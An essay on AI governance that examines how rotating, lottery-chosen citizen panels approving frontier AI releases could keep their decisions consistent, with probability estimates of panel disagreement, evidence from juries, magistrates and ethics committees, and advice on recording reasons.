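# Keeping decisions consistent when rotating citizen panels approve AI releases

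## What rotating citizen panels are and why their decisions may differ

A rotating citizen panel is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who decide one or more cases before a new group replaces them. Several writers have proposed giving lottery-chosen bodies a say over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. If rotating panels ruled on whether a developer may release a particular system, each panel would have different members, so two very similar releases could get different decisions.

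Selection by lottery is usually called *sortition*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* defines it as the random selection of citizens who represent the wider population, and pairs it with deliberation, or reasoned debate on matters of common concern. Organizers typically invite a large random sample of people, then draw the members from those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex, region and education. The members hear experts, question them, argue among themselves and vote. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* cites an OECD count of almost 600 citizens' assemblies worldwide by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to city planning.

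Most of those assemblies gave advice on one broad question and then dissolved, so there was little reason to ask whether another assembly would have agreed. An approval panel would consider a developer's application to release a system. It would study the test results and safeguards, then make an *approval decision*: yes, no, or yes with conditions. Some months later, another panel would decide on another application, and people would inevitably compare the two decisions.

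### What people have proposed for AI

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for using sortition for AI. Later proposals are more specific, and they differ on whether citizens would decide about individual releases or only set general terms that somebody else applies. This difference matters a good deal for consistency.

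Vergne's essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* comes closest to proposing a standing system of panels. Separate juries would work in parallel on safety review, economic transition, rights and justice, and the "global commons". A "meta-jury" would resolve conflicts, and an open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert brief. The safety-review jury seems the natural body to decide on releases, but Vergne does not explicitly give it that power. The meta-jury also seems meant for conflicts between juries that sit at the same time, and Vergne does not discuss conflicts between a safety jury and its predecessor.

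AIRA, a constitution that students drafted around 2023 for an "Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority", is much more detailed. An assembly of 1,170 people, six drawn by lot from each of 195 countries, would meet for two weeks, about seven hours a day. They would spend roughly the first week learning and the second deliberating, and would adopt rules for AI companies by a two-thirds vote. The next assembly would consist entirely of new people. A committee of 25 would judge individual companies. Its members would not be drawn by lot, but the assembly would confirm them by a two-thirds vote. The drafters reason that judging companies calls for efficiency and expertise more than deliberation.

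The AIRA drafters concede that replacing all the members might look like starting anew each time, but they reply that two weeks is long enough for members to learn the subject and that the experts stay the same from one session to the next. They also considered replacing members in stages but rejected it because full rotation gives everyone equal time. Their reply on consistency is weak, because two weeks of study may make each assembly well informed without making it agree with the last one. And if the experts supply the continuity, the institution's memory is held by people who were not chosen by lottery, which is also a concern with any permanent staff.

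Two other proposals concern only general terms. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans to choose three model "constitutions", the documents that set out the values and directives a developer trains a model to follow. Developers that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. Council members would serve for two years after three months of briefing. They would choose from texts submitted by AI companies, research organizations and members of the public, and later councils could keep, amend or replace the choices. The government's AI testing center would evaluate the submissions but have no vote on the selection, and it could call the council back if capabilities changed.

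In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore proposes an even broader process, with an online consultation through the big AI platforms, then live online deliberation, then national assemblies leading up to a global one. This would produce a worldwide AI constitution that no court could enforce, similar in standing to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

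The following month, Landemore and Tang (2026) turned to the speed of development in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They compare the race between companies, and between Washington and Beijing, to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but players defect if they lose faith in the others. They argue that the players need assurance, which requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. In their view, evaluators hired by the companies and working to thresholds the companies define cannot reassure a rival, but an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments might. This assembly would consider the pace of all frontier AI development rather than whether to approve one company's product.

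None of these proposals clearly lets people chosen by lot decide on individual releases. Vergne leaves room for it, and AIRA comes close but gives the case-by-case work to a committee. The reluctance makes sense, because citizens' assemblies are slow, whereas a release file is technical, partly secret and urgent. Assemblies are good at saying in general terms what risks a society should bear and for what benefits, but someone still has to decide whether a given system meets those terms.

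No approval panel of this kind appears to exist as of early December 2026. The global consultation was still a proposal when Landemore (2026) discussed it in October on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring citizen deliberation into international AI governance, and it has no power over products. The nearest practical trials, which Landemore recounts, were consultations that companies ran. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In 2022 Meta held a forum on harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. Participants in these consultations could not stop a release. The discussion of approval panels below therefore relies on evidence from other institutions and on argument.

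### How US officials handle releases now

US government officials have begun to intervene in releases case by case. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* describes an arrangement that depends on developers offering their models.

Officials sometimes acted without waiting for an offer. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the outcome a de facto licensing system.

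All of this happened before the framework was complete. The White House says it finalized the text on August 1. Allen (2026) says in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has not disclosed the framework's contents, the companies taking part, or its legal basis. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, which is suing for the documents and so is hardly neutral, but in mid-October Conner also found the framework unpublished and could not tell which models it covered. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which an American agency publishes a draft rule and takes comments on it.

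Outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated like cases alike that summer, when Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days. The company may have added safeguards, officials may have learned something new, or different officials may have won an internal argument. Without a published standard or published reasons, each explanation fits. Citizen panels may look erratic, but the available alternative is not a perfectly consistent regulator either. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) asks that any governance structure be representative, transparent and accountable. Choosing panel members by lottery helps make a panel representative but does not by itself make it transparent or accountable.

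### When are two releases alike?

Two hypothetical releases, A and B, have the same safeguards and the same results on dangerous-capability tests, which measure how much a system could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The only difference is that B can act through more outside tools. A can search the web and run code, while B can also send email, make payments and operate other companies' software.

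If one panel approves AI system A in March and a new panel refuses system B in June, the two decisions can be consistent under one approval standard and inconsistent under another.

Suppose the standard forbids any release that scores above a fixed threshold on the capability tests unless certain safeguards are in place. Tools make no difference under this standard. A and B are then *like releases*, meaning they do not differ in any respect the standard treats as relevant, so the two answers contradict each other.

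If the developer must instead show that the system, as people will use it, is unlikely to cause serious harm, the tools matter. Access to payments and email gives a misused or malfunctioning system more ways to do damage, so a panel may be right to refuse B after approving A, and approving B merely because A had passed would be a mistake.

A vaguer standard makes disagreement more likely. If the standard is that the benefits to the public must outweigh the risks, the extra tools count both for and against B, since they make it more useful and more dangerous. Two panels could agree that the tools matter but disagree about whether they favor approval, so each panel would in effect be writing part of the standard itself.

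In his 1987 article *Precedent*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer made the general point that no two cases are identical in every respect, so a past decision can govern a later one only through a rule about which similarities count. The facts of the two cases alone can't supply that rule. For A and B, it must come from either the approval standard or the first panel that decides the question about tools and states its answer.

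Conditional approval complicates this a little, because a panel could approve B provided that the developer switches off the additional tools. B would then be practically the same as A, so a panel that refused it even in that form would need to explain why.

### Why two panels might answer differently

If A and B are alike under the standard but A passes and B fails, the cause may lie in the panel's members, in what they saw and how they worked, or in circumstances outside the panel.

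The most obvious reason panels may decide differently is that their members differ. Panels matched for age and region can still differ in their attitudes to risk, their trust in technology companies, or whether they include an unusually persuasive member. If two panels receive the same file and the same briefing on the same day, any difference in their decisions comes from their members and how their discussions happened to go. The probability that two such panels reach different decisions is the *disagreement rate*, which organizers can measure.

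The information panels receive and the procedures they follow also vary, often without anyone intending it. The March panel reads a table of test scores, while the June panel watches a live demonstration in which a system much like B empties a test bank account. A cautious expert speaks first to one panel and last, just before the vote, to the other. The voting threshold is a simple majority for one panel and two-thirds for the other. Whoever writes the briefing can also shift the result by choosing what goes on the first page.

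Decisions may also differ because circumstances have changed. Between March and June, someone might publish a technique that defeats the safeguard that A and B share, or the legislature might rewrite the standard. One test is to imagine recalling the March panel in June and showing it what has happened since. If it would have good reason to answer differently, the new panel's different answer is not a fault in the system.

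Of the three, only a changed world clearly justifies a different answer. A change of members gives the refused developer no reason that has anything to do with B. Better information is a harder case. If the June panel simply had superior evidence about facts that were already true in March, its answer may well be the better one. But the same evidence would then count against A, and the right response is to reopen A's approval, since otherwise one developer stays on the market and the other stays off it because of the order in which the evidence arrived. (A changed world can also call for a second look at A. The broken safeguard is broken in both systems. The March panel did nothing wrong, but that does not settle whether A should remain available.)

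Researchers who study judgment use the term *noise* for unwanted variation that comes from members or procedure. In practice, several causes of variation occur together. Three months after A, there is a new panel, a revised set of tests and a recent incident in the news, and a critic who sees only "yes" and "no" cannot tell how much each contributed to the difference.

### Why consistency matters, and the case for fresh judgment

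The oldest argument for consistency is equal treatment. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin described what he called checkerboard laws, which settle a moral dispute by dividing people along arbitrary lines. His example was a law that made abortion a crime for women born in even years and legal for those born in odd ones. Such a law might be a fair compromise, since each camp gets its way half the time, but almost everyone still rejects it. Dworkin explained this by appealing to *integrity*, the idea that a state should act toward all its citizens on one coherent set of principles. Rotating panels could produce a checkerboard without anyone designing it. Even if each panel acts on a principle it sincerely holds, a developer refused in June might have been approved in March only because different citizens were drawn for the panel. The public would also have a complaint, because people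 exposed to a system approved by the laxer panel would get less protection than the stricter panel thought they were owed.

Dworkin also supplies an objection to this use of his work. His earlier essay "Hard Cases" argues that decisions about rights must be consistent from one person to the next, while decisions about collective goals require much less consistency. A legislature that subsidizes one aircraft manufacturer this month to stimulate production, for example, does not owe another manufacturer a subsidy next month. Release approvals could be similar, since a society managing its total exposure to AI risk might reasonably accept one system with B's powers and refuse the next. This argument has force, but it requires a panel to adopt the goal openly and explain why total exposure matters, so it does not justify a refusal that resulted from which citizens happened to be selected.

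Predictability is a more practical concern, because developers plan safeguards months before applying. A developer that can tell what earned approval last time has reason to build it. If approval depends heavily on which panelists turn up, another safeguard does less to improve its chances, and the developer may spend the money on presentation instead. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) gives some sense of the effects of unpredictability. It reports that by late June the proposed vetting of models had left some in the industry longing for the style of regulation they had under President Biden. But as Schauer pointed out, a decision-maker who follows the past will sometimes have to give an answer that looks second-best today.

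Inconsistent panels also let developers gain by reapplying or by choosing when to apply. If three panels in ten would approve a system, and the developer may reapply without changing it, the chance that at least one of three independent panels approves it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A rule against resubmitting an unchanged system prevents this, and drawing the panel only after the application is in prevents developers from waiting for a friendly group. The decision still depends partly on which panel is drawn, but developers can no longer exploit that. Mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals also don't cancel out, because once a developer publishes a dangerous system's weights, the files that allow anyone to run it, they can't be recalled by refusing a similar system later.

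Landemore and Tang's argument adds a reason for consistency that is specific to AI. An assembly that serves as a witness has to be credible to rivals. If one panel held back an American company's system in May and the next cleared a comparable Chinese system in June, the US government probably wouldn't attribute the difference to sampling variation.

There is also a serious case for letting panels differ. People turn to sortition because they want the public's current judgment, and a rule that ties each panel to the last one weakens that. In the extreme case, later panels would only apply the decisions of the first few, which would have had the least experience with AI. AIRA favors rotation partly because short terms leave lobbyists little time to build relationships, but binding precedent would give lobbyists a reason to focus on whichever panel first considers an important question. Juries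 give some reason to think that differing decisions are acceptable, since no jury has to follow another's verdict and legal systems have tolerated this for centuries. However, juries mostly settle disputed facts about a single past event and do not license a line of products.

The case for fresh judgment is strongest on what the standard should be and weakest on how to apply it within a short period, because public values change little between March and June. Frazier's council shows one way to divide these tasks, since each new council may rethink the constitutions while every developer who applies in the meantime faces the same three. An approval panel cannot separate the tasks as neatly, because no standard will anticipate everything. The first panel to meet a system like B has to decide whether outside tools matter, which is a judgment about values as much as about facts. Dworkin's idea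 of integrity leaves the next panel room to decide differently, since he allowed that an institution faithful to its principles will sometimes break with a narrow line of past decisions to follow a deeper principle. But to do so, the panel has to know what the earlier panel decided and why, and has to say what it now thinks was wrong.

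## Estimating and measuring disagreement between panels

How often two panels would disagree about the same release depends largely on how divided the public is and how many people sit on each panel. Simple probability gives a first estimate. It leaves out deliberation, which is a serious omission, but it identifies the cases where disagreement is most likely and gives figures to compare with the records of real juries, judges and committees.

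### A first estimate

Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn panel approves a particular release. Two independently drawn panels disagree when one approves and the other refuses. Either panel could be the one that approves, and each case has probability q(1 − q), so the disagreement rate is 2q(1 − q). It is zero if every possible panel would give the same answer, and it peaks at 50% when q is one-half.

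Calculating q requires assumptions about how panel members vote. Suppose 55% of the public would vote yes after hearing the case, the organizers draw members at random, and each member votes independently. Under a simple majority, a panel of 25 needs 13 yes votes to approve, and the binomial distribution gives q = 69.4%. Two such panels would disagree 42% of the time. With 101 members, q rises to 84.4% and disagreement falls to 26%. With 501 members, q is 98.8% and disagreement is 2%.

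A 55 to 45 split in public opinion would produce a comfortable win in a national referendum, but a panel of 25 could easily decide the other way because of who happened to be selected. Such panels tend to be small. Frazier's proposed council would have 100 members, and the paired citizens' juries described below had 17 or 18 each.

Requiring a two-thirds vote does not necessarily prevent panels from disagreeing. The table shows the disagreement rate under both voting rules for a release with 55% support and for one with two-thirds support.

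| Members per panel | 55% support, simple majority | 55% support, two-thirds rule | Two-thirds support, simple majority | Two-thirds support, two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 42% | 23% | 8% | 50% |
| 101 | 26% | 2% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| 501 | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 50% |

The two-thirds rule settles the 55% case, because nearly all large panels would refuse. But a release with two-thirds support, which large panels would almost always approve by simple majority, now has about an even chance of approval, and adding members doesn't help. The rule has moved the level of support at which panels disagree most from one half to two-thirds. A higher bar may be justified for other reasons, such as the difficulty of recalling a dangerous system, but whether it makes panels more consistent depends on where public support for actual releases tends to fall.

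Reapplication lets developers benefit from the instability, because they resubmit refusals and nobody resubmits approvals. Over k independent panels, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which gives the earlier figure of 66% when q is 0.3 and k is 3. A release that 45% of the public supports has almost exactly a 0.3 chance of approval by a panel of 25 voting by simple majority, so a developer with three tries will probably get approval for something most people would refuse. With 101 members, the chance over three tries is 40%, and with 501 it is about 4%. These figures assume that each panel ignores the earlier refusals. A panel that knows about them will probably be warier, so the true figures may be lower.

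### How large a panel needs to be

The calculation above takes one case at a time. In *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) ask more generally how many people a panel needs for its choice to stand in for the whole population's. They assume uniform random selection with no demographic quotas, and measure how well the panel represents the population on a trait by the Wasserstein distance. This is roughly how much of the panel's distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the population's.

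For a trait on a scale from 0 to 1, the panel size needed to keep this distance below ε with high probability is proportional to 1/ε². Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many people. The required size doesn't depend on the size of the population, so a panel of 500 can represent a country of 300 million about as well as a country of 3 million.

Their two applications are dividing a budget among projects and choosing where to put a facility. Neither is a yes-or-no vote, but one theorem about facilities is close to one because its proof reduces the problem to a choice between two points. Each person judges a place by its distance from their ideal location, and the panel picks the place that minimizes its own members' total distance. The theorem limits the chance that this place is far from the population's best one.

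In a two-way vote where a minority share m prefers the less popular answer, the bound in that proof limits the probability that a panel of k members picks that answer to (4m(1 − m))^(k/2). If the minority is 25%, 21 members are enough to keep the probability below 5%. If it is 45%, the formula requires about 600, while the exact binomial calculation gives about 270. The formula is more cautious because the bound has to hold for any arrangement of opinions between the two points. As the minority approaches half, the required number grows without limit. Brustle and colleagues also prove that, for any panel size, there is some closely balanced population for which the panel picks the less popular answer at least a quarter of the time.

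These theorems mostly judge a panel by how well it serves the population, which is an easier test to pass than consistency. Brustle and colleagues cite a result by Anshelevich and Postl that a single person chosen at random to decide alone, a "random dictator", produces on average at most three times the lowest possible total cost. Yet if 55% of the public supported a release, two random dictators would disagree about it 49.5% of the time. When the public is almost evenly split, either decision suits about as many people, so this inconsistency hardly reduces total welfare, but it still matters to a developer whose release was refused while a similar one was approved.

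Organizers use quotas in practice, but Brustle and colleagues leave the effect of quotas on panel size as an open problem. For a yes-or-no vote, demographic quotas probably help only a little. Even if 65% of women and 45% of men would approve a release, fixing the number of women on each panel would reduce the standard deviation of the yes share by only 2%. Matching panels on their members' prior attitudes to AI would reduce it more, provided those attitudes predict how people vote after hearing the evidence.

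### What deliberation does to the numbers

The binomial model assumes that members vote independently, but they no longer do once they start talking to each other. If a panel happens to include a persuasive software engineer, that person may change ten votes. The members' votes are then correlated, so the panel provides less information than the same number of independent votes would.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent voters, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two members' votes. If ρ is only 0.05, a panel of 101 is equivalent to about 17 independent voters and a panel of 501 to about 19, and no panel exceeds 20. In the 55% example, disagreement would be about 45% with 101 members and 44% with 501, compared with 26% and 2% under independence. Nobody knows what ρ would be for an approval panel, but even a small value would remove most of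 the benefit of a larger panel.

Deliberating in separate rooms would help. If 500 members deliberated in 20 groups of 25 and then pooled their votes, with a correlation of 0.05 between votes within each room and none between rooms, the panel would be equivalent to about 227 independent voters. However, each member would hear no more than a twentieth of the discussion.

Deliberation can also make panels more consistent, if the evidence moves all of them the same way. If learning about a release raises support from 55% to 70%, disagreement between two panels of 25 falls from 42% to 3%. (Anything else that pushes both panels in the same direction, such as members who serve on both, also lowers disagreement, whether or not the push is toward a better answer.)

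A lopsided final vote is poor evidence that another panel would agree. Suppose discussion tends to enlarge a panel's initial majority. One panel starts at 13 to 12 in favor and ends at 21 to 4 in favor, while another starts at 13 to 12 against and ends at 20 to 5 against. Replacing one member at the start could have reversed either result, even though both final votes look decisive.

Experiments with mock juries suggest that this worry is realistic. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman studied 3,048 jury-eligible people in Phoenix, Arizona, who formed 509 mock juries of about six members. The juries considered punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. Each person first gave a private judgment, and then the jury deliberated and reached a joint one.

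The study built on an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which 899 people in Austin, Texas, judged 28 personal injury cases without deliberating. Some rated how outrageous the defendant's conduct was from 0 to 6, others rated how severely they wanted to punish it on a similar scale, and others named a dollar amount. The researchers combined random sets of 12 answers into "synthetic juries" and compared their medians. On the rating scales, the synthetic juries ranked the cases in much the same order, as did rich and poor people, and men and women. In dollars, one jury's median predicted another's very poorly. Schkade and colleagues blame the dollar scale, which has no upper limit or reference point, so two people who are equally angry at a company may have no common way of turning that anger into money.

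Deliberation made the dollar awards less predictable. In 21% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had named beforehand. The published version, *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), attributes the upward shift to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. On the rating scale, deliberation pushed high ratings up and low ratings down, a pattern psychologists call group polarization.

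Exxon helped pay for the research while it was appealing a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and it had an obvious interest in evidence that juries are erratic. Other scholars have found real awards more orderly. Schkade and colleagues discuss work by Eisenberg and colleagues, who could predict punitive awards reasonably well from the compensatory award in the same case, at least on a logarithmic scale. But a moderate error on a logarithmic scale can be enormous in dollars.

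An approval decision resembles the rating scale more than the dollar award because it has only a few possible answers. Conditions on a release can be more like the dollar award, because a panel that limits the number of users in the first stage, or sets a waiting period before the next, has to choose a number with no natural reference point. It may also be easier to argue for one more safeguard than for one fewer. Panels that agree on which releases are riskier may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Organizers could detect this by having members rate each release on a fixed scale before they vote.

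### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe three ways deciders can vary. *Level noise* is a difference in general strictness, as when one panel approves most releases and another approves few. *Pattern noise* is a difference in how deciders respond to particular cases. Two panels might approve the same share of releases overall, while one is stricter on coding systems and the other on systems that talk to children. *Occasion noise* is variation in the same decider at different times, perhaps because of the order of the witnesses or the morning's news.

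*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much decision-makers can disagree. It examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, the magistrate chose between a personal bond, which requires no cash payment up front, and a secured one. No two magistrates heard the same case, so the researchers matched similar ones. For each pair of magistrates, they sampled about 1,000 sets of three cases, each containing one case, a similar case before the same magistrate, and a similar case before the other. The same magistrate decided similar cases the same way about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time.

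The cases were similar but not identical, so some of the remaining 24% may reflect differences between cases rather than occasion noise. Before comparing magistrates, the researchers also removed about 18% of the cases, which none of their simple models of a magistrate's behavior could explain. They read the paperwork for 100 of these, and all 100 were explained by form errors, criminal records from other counties, or details that the magistrate knew but the database lacked. Anyone auditing panels should expect the same problem, since two decisions can look inconsistent when the record omits the fact that explains the difference.

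Magistrates granted personal bonds in only 17.5% of cases, and two people who granted them at that rate without looking at the file would agree about 71% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues' description of 55% agreement as close to random guessing is therefore a little misleading. Agreement well below 71% suggests level noise, meaning that some magistrates grant bonds far more readily than others, although the matched cases may also differ from the full set. There were also signs of pattern noise. When the researchers applied their models of two magistrates to defendants aged 24 or under who were accused of assaulting a family member and had at most one prior warrant, the models' outputs differed in 305 of 326 cases.

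A magistrate decides alone, while a panel averages the views of many people, so differences between individuals should partly cancel out. But these magistrates did the same job thousands of times under the same rules, and a citizen panel would be new to it. The comparison supports only the claim that experience and a shared legal standard do not by themselves make decision-makers agree.

### Citizens' juries run in parallel

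The closest evidence on citizen panels comes from a study that put the same question to two citizens' juries, small groups that hear witnesses for several days and then vote. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) describes two three-day juries in Greater Manchester, each completed by 17 members. Both juries heard the same five expert witnesses and considered whether a health service body should be allowed to build a new database from patients' records for purposes such as research, and who should have access to it.

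Across the two juries, 33 of 34 members supported using the data for research. Of these, 24 wanted patients to be able to opt out, six wanted patients to have to opt in, and three wanted no consent process. The juries gave very similar reasons, and both treated public benefit as the main justification for access. But the first was keener on sharing, while the second was more cautious and wanted patients to have more control. Two approval panels that differed in this way might both approve a release but attach quite different conditions.

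*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries on AI, each with 18 members. One met in Manchester and the other in Coventry, for five days each, with the same materials, witness presentations and facilitators. The organizers matched the members to the population on demographics and prior attitudes to automated decisions. In four scenarios, members chose between an AI system that was less accurate but fully explained its decisions, one that was very accurate but gave no explanation, and one in between.

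The Manchester and Coventry juries voted similarly in three of the scenarios. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching kidneys to patients. They were more divided in a criminal justice scenario, where 15 chose the fully explained system, 13 the middle one and 8 the most accurate. The two juries differed in a scenario about recruiting employees. The Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one. If each jury had been choosing a system, only Coventry's would have reached a clear decision in that scenario.

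If all the jurors had voted independently and come from the same pool of opinion, a gap that wide in support for the middle system would occur only about 2% of the time. The chance of finding one such gap among four scenarios is higher, but the gap is also consistent with discussion having swayed one jury. The results otherwise fit the simple model well, since the juries agreed firmly where opinion was lopsided. But two pairs of juries are far too few to estimate a disagreement rate, and neither pair was deciding whether a company could sell its product.

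### Running a noise audit

A noise audit measures disagreement directly by giving the same file to several decision-makers who don't confer. In one example from *Noise*, executives at an insurance company expected two of their underwriters to differ by about 10% when pricing the same policy, but the median difference was 55%.

For group decisions, the best precedent is English research ethics committees, which have up to 18 expert and lay members and decide whether medical studies may go ahead. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyzed three exercises, in each of which many committees reviewed the same study. On a trial of Chinese herbal medicine, nine committees gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or more information, and six gave an unfavorable one. On a study of sleep boxes for newborns, the split was 15 to 5. On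 a trial involving blood transfusions for premature infants, nine committees eventually approved and three refused.

These counts give disagreement rates. The 15 committees that considered herbal medicine form 105 pairs, and 54 of those pairs, or 51%, disagreed. (The rate can slightly exceed 50% because no committee is paired with itself.) The rates for the other two studies are 39% and 41%. The first two rates are probably too high, since those committees could not question the researchers, and Trace and Kolstoe think some opinions would have changed if they had. The committees reviewing the transfusion trial did get answers, and the three that refused all objected to enrolling babies unless their parents opted out. Their disagreement with the other committees was about what the standard permits, much like a disagreement about whether extra tools matter to an AI release.

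The committees agreed even less about reasons. In the herbal medicine exercise they raised 130 themes, but only eight came up in more than half the committees. On average, 23% of the themes in a committee's minutes were ones that most committees had raised. In the other two exercises the figure was about a third. An audit that counted only approvals and refusals would miss this disagreement, so auditors should also compare the conditions that panels attach.

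The transfusion exercise is also the best model for an audit, because the committees did not know they were taking part in one. Committees in the other two exercises did know, and Trace and Kolstoe noticed that some seemed to overcompensate while others said oddly little. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and colleagues, 2016) describes how the transfusion exercise was kept secret. The national authority first asked committee chairs to agree in general to a comparison exercise. It then identified committees that did not share an administrator, and each received the application through the usual online system. When administrators recognized the duplicate, the authority confided in them so that the members would stay unaware.

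An AI approval body could measure disagreement by sending some applications to two panels. It would choose these applications at random, since picking controversial ones would overstate how often panels disagree. It would draw one pool of citizens, assign them at random to the two panels, and give both panels the same documents, recorded testimony and voting rule. Members could know that some applications go to two panels without knowing which. They should vote privately before and after deliberating, so that auditors can tell whether the panels already disagreed or came to disagree during discussion. The body also has to decide in advance what happens when the panels reach different decisions. Treating a split as a refusal is simple, but it makes approval harder for duplicated applications than for the rest. If each panel independently has probability q of approving an application, the chance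 of approval falls from q to q².

Giving single cases to two panels measures total noise but cannot separate its kinds. If two panels each decide the same six files, a difference in their overall approval rates suggests level noise, and disagreements that remain after allowing for that difference come from pattern and occasion noise. To isolate occasion noise, a panel would have to see the same file twice, but people who have spent a week on a file will remember it.

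The main obstacle is the small number of cases. If 30 duplicated cases show 25% disagreement, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 30), or about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Halving the standard error takes 120 cases. Auditors would need about 250 duplicated cases before a reform and another 250 after it to have a good chance of detecting a drop in disagreement from 25% to 15%. An approval body for frontier AI is unlikely to receive that many applications even over several years, so most testing would have to use past or invented case files and shorter hearings, and the results would only partly apply to full panels.

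To interpret a disagreement rate, auditors also need to know how often panels approve. If two panels each approved 90% of applications at random, they would disagree 18% of the time. An observed rate of 18% would then be the rate expected if the contents of the file made no difference. If panels approved half of all applications, random decisions would produce 50% disagreement, so 18% would look fairly good.

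Even a precise average disagreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is spread across cases. A rate of 25% could mean that every case has about an 85% chance of going one way, or that half the cases are certain and the other half are coin tosses. With two panels per file, these possibilities can look identical. Giving a few files to many panels, as the ethics committees' exercises did, would tell them apart and identify which releases divide the public so closely that the outcome depends on who is drawn for the panel.

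## Writing down the reasons for a decision

The panel that considers system B in June needs to know why the March panel approved system A. It can learn from a 14 to 11 vote that opinion was divided, but not whether the members approved A because it had few tools or never discussed the tools. Written reasons can provide this information if the members' reasons fit together and the record contains the ones that actually persuaded them, though a panel can fail to meet either condition.

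### What a usable decision contains

A panel should begin with the exact question it was asked, including the version of the system and the tools it can use, since developers keep updating their products. It should then give its finding and vote on each criterion in the approval standard, and identify the decisive reason, meaning the fact or judgment without which it would have answered differently. If it rejected a serious objection, it should briefly explain why, to help the next panel when the same expert raises it again. Any conditions have to be specific enough for an inspector to check. Dissenters should explain their reasons too, because they may turn out to be right. Finally, the panel should state what evidence would change its answer, which is probably the easiest item to forget.

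In an invented example, a panel of 25 members decides on release A under an approval standard that requires adequate safeguards against both biological and cyber misuse.

> We were asked whether the developer may release version 1 of system A to the public, able to search the web and run code but with no other tools. We approved the release with conditions, because A meets both criteria. We found the biological safeguards adequate by 19 votes to 6. The system gave no useful help in 596 of 600 attempts to get restricted information, and the four failures revealed nothing that is hard to find elsewhere. We found the cyber safeguards adequate by 16 votes to 9. The developer's monitoring cut off 38 of the 40 testers who tried to plan an attack with the system. Asked for their overall view, 14 members favored release and 11 opposed it. The decisive reason was that A cannot send messages, spend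 money or operate other companies' software, so a person has to carry out any attack it helps to plan. We did not consider whether a system with those tools would pass. We rejected the objection that users could connect A to other software themselves. Some will, but the monitoring covers them too. The developer must add no tools without a new application, and must report any method of defeating the safeguards within 72 hours. The nine members who dissented on the cyber safeguards objected that the testers had only two weeks, while serious attackers will have months. We would change our answer if a method defeated the monitoring in more than one attempt in ten.

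The March panel left open whether a system with B's extra tools would pass, so the June panel could refuse B without contradicting the approval of A. If the March panel had written that tools make no difference as long as the monitoring works, refusing B would conflict with that reasoning, and the June panel would have to explain why it disagreed. Using the same headings in every decision also helps auditors notice when two panels reach the same answer for different reasons.

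### When the reasons do not add up to the result

In the specimen, the votes on the two criteria lead to the same decision as the members' overall view. With three members, the criterion votes and the overall view might conflict.

| | Biological safeguards adequate? | Cyber safeguards adequate? | Approve the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
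| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Nobody can write a coherent decision from these votes. By majority vote, the panel found both the biological and the cyber safeguards adequate, and the standard permits any release with adequate safeguards, but two of the three members oppose this one. Each member is consistent, but the votes conflict because the two majorities have only one member in common.

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, two American law professors, noticed this pattern in courts with several judges and named it the *doctrinal paradox*. In their standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Most of the judges can accept each point even though most of them find the defendant not liable.

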